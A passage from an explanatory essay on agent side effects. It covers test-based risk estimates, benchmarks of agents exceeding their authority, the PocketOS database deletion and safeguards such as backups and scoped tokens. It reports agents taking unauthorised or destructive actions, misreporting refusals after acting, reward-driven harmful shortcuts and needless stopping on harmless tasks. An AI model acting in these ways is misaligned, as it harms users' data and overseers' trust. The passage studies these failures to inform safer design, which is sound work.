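To see why, we can pick one of the 1,000 runs at random and treat it as the next run. It shows a kind of side effect missing from the other 999 only if it is one of the 12 runs whose kind appeared exactly once, and the chance of picking one of those is 12 in 1,000. If the agent then did 10,000 real jobs under the same conditions, about 120 would have side effects that the tests had never shown. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 cases, and it doesn't measure how serious the unseen side effects would be. If no kind had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but unseen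 kinds could still exist.

### When these estimates fail

Both calculations assume that the test runs are a random sample of the agent's future work. Suppose one test job in 100 involves a folder linked to live data, and the agent does harm in a tenth of those jobs. The overall rate is 0.1 per cent, so there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 runs will show no harm. At a company where a fifth of jobs involve linked folders, the rate would be 2 per cent, nearly seven times the supposed upper bound. Williams and colleagues found that even the choice of ordinary conversations affects accuracy. Their estimates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average with recent conversations, and by 2.44 with public ones from 2023 and 2024.

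Further training changes the policy, so it can also make test results out of date. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so clean test results for the previous model would not have ruled it out in the new one. Developers who train an agent on the failures they have found also can't rely on the same tests to show that it is safe. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* reports one humanoid that passed every test it had failed during training but still fell from other starting positions.

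More runs don't help if the simulator lacks the mechanism that causes the harm. An agent could run a deletion script a million times on disks without junctions and never delete a live file through one. The formula would give an upper bound of three in a million, but only for disks without junctions.

Testing also finds a harm only if it shows up in what the testers measure. If their checks detect only a tenth of harmful runs, the true rate after 1,000 apparently clean runs could still be as high as about 3 per cent, rather than 0.3 per cent. If the checks never detect a certain harm, it could occur at any rate without the tests showing it. Williams and colleagues used language models to grade the replies, and warn that these graders often rely on the tested model's written reasoning to detect deception.

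Testers can reduce this last problem by recording every change, rather than checking only for harms on a list. If they had run the September script on a test machine with the same junctions, comparing the whole disk before and after would have revealed the missing files even to someone who had never heard of junctions. The comparison could still miss later damage, such as another program failing that night because its data was gone.

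## Does the common sense of language models prevent side effects?

The robot in the vase example had no information about whether people mind broken vases unless somebody supplied it. A language model is trained on text about vases, heirlooms and files, and can explain why people would be upset to lose them. This gives some reason to hope that the designer doesn't have to list everything people mind, and can describe the task and leave the rest to the agent's common sense, as an employer does with a new assistant.

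The argument is most promising for harms that the agent predicts but the designer never thought of. However, an agent can do damage for several reasons.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know that the effect is bad | The robot thinks nobody minds a broken vase | Information about what people mind |
| The agent doesn't know a fact about its surroundings | The vase is behind a curtain | A better view of the room |
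| The agent could find out but doesn't check | The robot could look behind the curtain but walks straight through it | A habit of checking |
| The agent knows enough but acts anyway | The robot sees the vase and knocks it over | A change in how it chooses actions |

Even if the robot knows what people value, it might not know what is behind the curtain, or look there to find out. It also might not go round a vase it can see.

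### Will agents pay to spare an animal?

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine language models in charge of tractors bringing corn to a barn on a simulated farm. Whenever an animal, a hay bale or a rock blocked the way, the tractor stopped and the model chose whether to drive over it or go round. Going round usually used 2 units of fuel, and each tractor had plenty. Driving over an animal carried no penalty, while driving over a rock used 10 units and damaged the tractor. The models almost never hit rocks, so they understood the choice.

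In one version of the instructions, the crew's score depended on deliveries, teamwork and "morality". The instructions didn't define morality or mention animals. The other version left morality out. The table shows how often each model drove over an animal in its way.

| Model | Instructions mention morality | Instructions leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
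| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8 per cent with the morality instruction and had no comparable result without it.

The first column of results supports the hopeful argument. Five models spared over 94 per cent of the animals, although nobody had told them that animals mattered. The second column shows that the same models rarely used this knowledge unless the instructions mentioned morality. When they did, Haiku reasoned that a pig is a living creature and that a moral agent would avoid harming it, but otherwise it called the same pig "just an obstacle". DeepSeek considered that it might be supposed to avoid animals, but found no penalty for hitting them and kept driving.

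The morality instruction was also fragile. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, raised Sonnet 5's rate from about 3 to 18 per cent and Gemini's from about 4 to 39 per cent. A neutral passage of the same length had no such effect. With reasoning switched off, Haiku's rate under the morality instruction rose from 4.5 to 94.3 per cent.

All the models also took corn from a neighbour's field, and the morality instruction didn't significantly change this. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the instruction affected the treatment of animals because the game stopped and presented each animal as an explicit choice, which it didn't do for the theft. If so, common sense is less useful against harms that nobody points out to the model.

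The results are better evidence of how easily instructions change a model's priorities than of how it would drive a real tractor, because many of the models described the task as a game or simulation, where driving over a pig harms no real animal. However, the instructions told the models to treat the task as real, and those that called it a game did not consistently kill more animals.

### Doing more than the user allowed

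Office assistants and coding agents more often have to judge how much a request permits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its authority and develops them into 286 tasks. For each task, the paper specifies what would complete it and which actions the user has not authorised. In one, the user asked for help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent used the user's account to post sensitive code there, then reported the correct fix.

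The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, with 6,864 runs in total. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for one of GLM 5.3.

In 91 matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs when the action would cause direct harm and 20.8 per cent when it would not. The difference is small and could be due to chance, which suggests that knowledge of harm was not holding the agents back. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort.

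Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping, because agents may ask more often when the limits are already clear to them. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every unauthorised proposal, which real users may not do.

The researchers based every task on situations in which an agent had gone too far, so the figure of 19.2 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary work. It also counts only the unauthorised actions they had specified, so it leaves out other side effects.

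*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark that compares every change an agent makes with a list of permitted ones, so it can detect even changes nobody expected. Across 2,211 runs of email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, 11 models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent of runs. Over half of the runs with unauthorised changes involved ambiguous requests, such as one to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice had sent two with that subject. The models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but they made a change without asking in 38.8 per cent of the runs with ambiguous requests. They had the complete contents of the mailbox, calendar and ticket system, so missing information about their surroundings can't explain these mistakes.

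*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested more directly whether an agent's judgement can replace stated limits. The researchers gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it had permission to do. It took out-of-scope actions in 17.1 per cent of the runs without the statement and in none of the runs with it. Stating limits therefore helps, but the designer has to know which limits to state.

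*SNARE* (2026) reports similar behaviour in 19.51 per cent of 10,000 runs with coding agents. Its method favoured scenarios that had already caused trouble, so this figure, too, is a poor guide to ordinary work. A good score on one safety test also does not guarantee a good score on another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Agreement was 0.10, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

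### What small agents know about their tools

An agent can value someone's data and still not realise that a particular tool will delete it. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office where every tool is labelled by its effect. Some tools only calculate or read, some make changes that the user can correct later, and some are destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

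In a test of 498 tasks, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was instructed to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action. It made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. It asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email, and it changed unrelated items in 10 per cent of tasks.

Training on correct examples removed these violations from the familiar kinds of task. But when the researchers moved the model to an online shop with new tools, it asked for confirmation much less often, apparently because it had associated confirmation with particular tool names. Labels describing each tool's effect helped only a little. Larger models may generalise better, but the experiment shows that an agent can learn to be careful with certain tools without learning why they need care.

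### Knowing about a harm and causing it anyway

*SEAM* (2026) reports tests of agents that use a computer through its screens. Each harmful task is paired with a harmless one that differs in a recorded fact. The models could state this fact correctly in 84 to 95 per cent of tasks. When the researchers asked about the same pages, the models recognised most of the harms that they then caused.

Part of this recognition may have been a general bias towards stopping. Without extended reasoning, the models' answer was to stop in 62 to 73 per cent of the harmful tasks, but also in 38 to 44 per cent of the harmless ones. Agents also confirmed harmful actions 17 to 27 percentage points less often when a crucial fact was on the current screen than when it was in an email they had read earlier.

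*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) shows that agents can make a similar mistake when looking at a record removes an option. The test uses 60 short stories about time travel. In one, a dance can go ahead only if a dragon head was on a van that left on Saturday. The agent can travel back and load the head, but it can't change anything it has already seen in a record. There is a 70 per cent chance that a photo shows the head left behind. If the agent looks at the photo before going back, its chance of success falls from 100 to 30 per cent.

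The agents knew this rule, but Claude Haiku 5.5 read such a harmful record in 28 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Luna in 39 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56 per cent. Afterwards, they usually gave up on the change or said that it would fail, so they understood what they had done. When every record carried a short reminder that reading a record could rule out some changes, the rates fell to 3, 6 and 1 per cent. The reminder did not identify the harmful records, so the models could already work out which ones they were.

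The time travel is artificial, but real checks can also have side effects. Opening a message may send a read receipt, and testing a small sample may use it up. So it is not always safe to tell an agent to look at everything before it acts.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simple grid worlds, where agents sometimes seemed to fail because of how they used information, not because they lacked it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes another pattern, in which agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. Training may contribute to such behaviour, since Dong and colleagues found that GRPO made harmful shortcuts more common when those shortcuts earned more reward.

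### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. It did so with a single call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* relays the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it had a problem with its login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Crane at first believed the newest recoverable backup was three months old, but later said Railway had recovered the more recent data.

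Railway confirmed the technical cause. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole account. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately and made their backups appear to be gone. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

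It is less certain why the agent deleted the volume. When Crane asked, it replied that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had not read Railway's documentation. A model writes such an explanation after the event, so it isn't a reliable record of what led to the decision, but this one fits the other facts. The agent also described deleting a volume as extremely destructive, so it could recognise the harm, at least afterwards. The most likely cause is that it didn't check which volume it was deleting.

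ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* mentions another case, from February 2026, in which an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta. Li and colleagues cite Yue's report as an example of how software that shortens a long conversation to fit the model's memory can omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting", so the agent carries on without it.

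Neither case tells us how often agents cause such damage.

### Which cause does the evidence point to?

Few of these failures happened because the models didn't know what people would object to. Most of the stronger models spared animals when the instructions mentioned morality, and the computer-use agents recognised most of the harms they caused. Failure to check or ask better explains PocketOS and the ambiguous emails. In the farm and time-travel experiments, the models had the relevant information but didn't act on it.

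These experiments can't show how many real accidents come from hidden facts, because researchers usually make the relevant information available so that they can blame the agent for ignoring it. Few of the tasks include anything like the junctions in the September 2026 deletion. Kovalenko and Redchych cite one test of hidden state, by Li (2026), in which the outcome of an agent's first attempt was still pending or its request had arrived twice. Leading agents repeated the action in 56 to 74 per cent of these runs.

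Language models therefore have the common sense that the hopeful argument relies on, but they use it less reliably than the argument assumes. Reminders help, but somebody has to think of them. The time-travel experiment shows that a general reminder can work even for harms it doesn't list, provided the agent can identify them itself.

### Which actions can people undo?

A mistake matters less if somebody can reverse it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore sorts agents' actions into five classes by how fully people can restore the earlier state, and applies these classes to 536 tools.

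| Class | Typical action | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads information without changing it | 333 |
| R1 | Makes a change that the user can reverse exactly | 31 |
| R2 | Makes a change that the user can reverse except for a small, acceptable difference | 18 |
| R3 | Destroys something within a closed system | 39 |
| R4 | Reveals something to outsiders, or has effects that the system can't classify | 115 |

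A change can be fully undone only if someone saved the complete earlier state, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public post, for example, doesn't fully undo it if people have already read it.

Classification is harder than it looks. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with help from an AI system, only 75 matched, and 67 of the new ratings were stricter. The two sets of ratings were sometimes based on different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it. Tests also revealed an exception to one draft rating, because the documented way to undo a Git commit did not fully restore the earlier state if the user had been in the middle of a merge.

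Restoring an earlier state can have side effects too. In another test, replacing a changed file with a saved copy brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later additions. A more careful merge kept the additions that were in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

### Backups, previews and permissions

Practical safeguards don't depend on the agent's common sense, but each depends on people having foreseen something.

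| Safeguard | What people don't need to foresee | What they do need to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | How the data will be lost | Which data matters, and which copies the agent could damage |
| Delayed deletion | Why someone will regret the deletion | Every route by which the agent can delete things |
| Preview | The particular mistake | Which effects the preview has to show |
| Confirmation | The agent's reason for acting | Which actions need approval |
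| Narrow permissions | What the agent will try to do | What the task requires, and what other access the agent could find |

Backups require the least foresight about what will cause a loss, because the same copy can restore a file after a faulty script, a misunderstanding or a fire. But the copy must be recent and, unlike the Git history in September, stored where the agent can't reach it. Backups also can't undo a sent email or a payment.

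Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. It didn't protect PocketOS because Railway had not applied it to the interface the agent used. Railway also lets users review a set of planned changes before any take effect. Such a preview helps only if it shows the real effects, so a preview of the September script would have had to follow the junctions.

Asking a person to confirm an action works when the person has information that the agent lacks, or notices something it missed. It also takes up the person's attention. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs through a system that asks for approval before actions in classes R2 to R4, and it would have asked 1,904 times. At that rate, someone supervising 20 runs would get about 31 requests a day. If one request in a thousand is harmful, that person sees a harmful one about once a month, and by then may be approving requests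 without reading them.

Narrow permissions can block a harmful action even when the agent is certain it is safe. A token limited to PocketOS's test environment would have kept the agent from deleting the live database, whatever it believed about the volume. Railway already offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admits that it was too easy to create a token with more access than the work required.

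In September, a rule that allowed the script to delete anything inside the mirror folder would not have been enough, because the junctions made the live files appear to be inside it. The operating system would have had to check where each file really was. That check would have protected the live files even if nobody had thought of junctions, but someone would still have had to set it up before the agent wrote its script.
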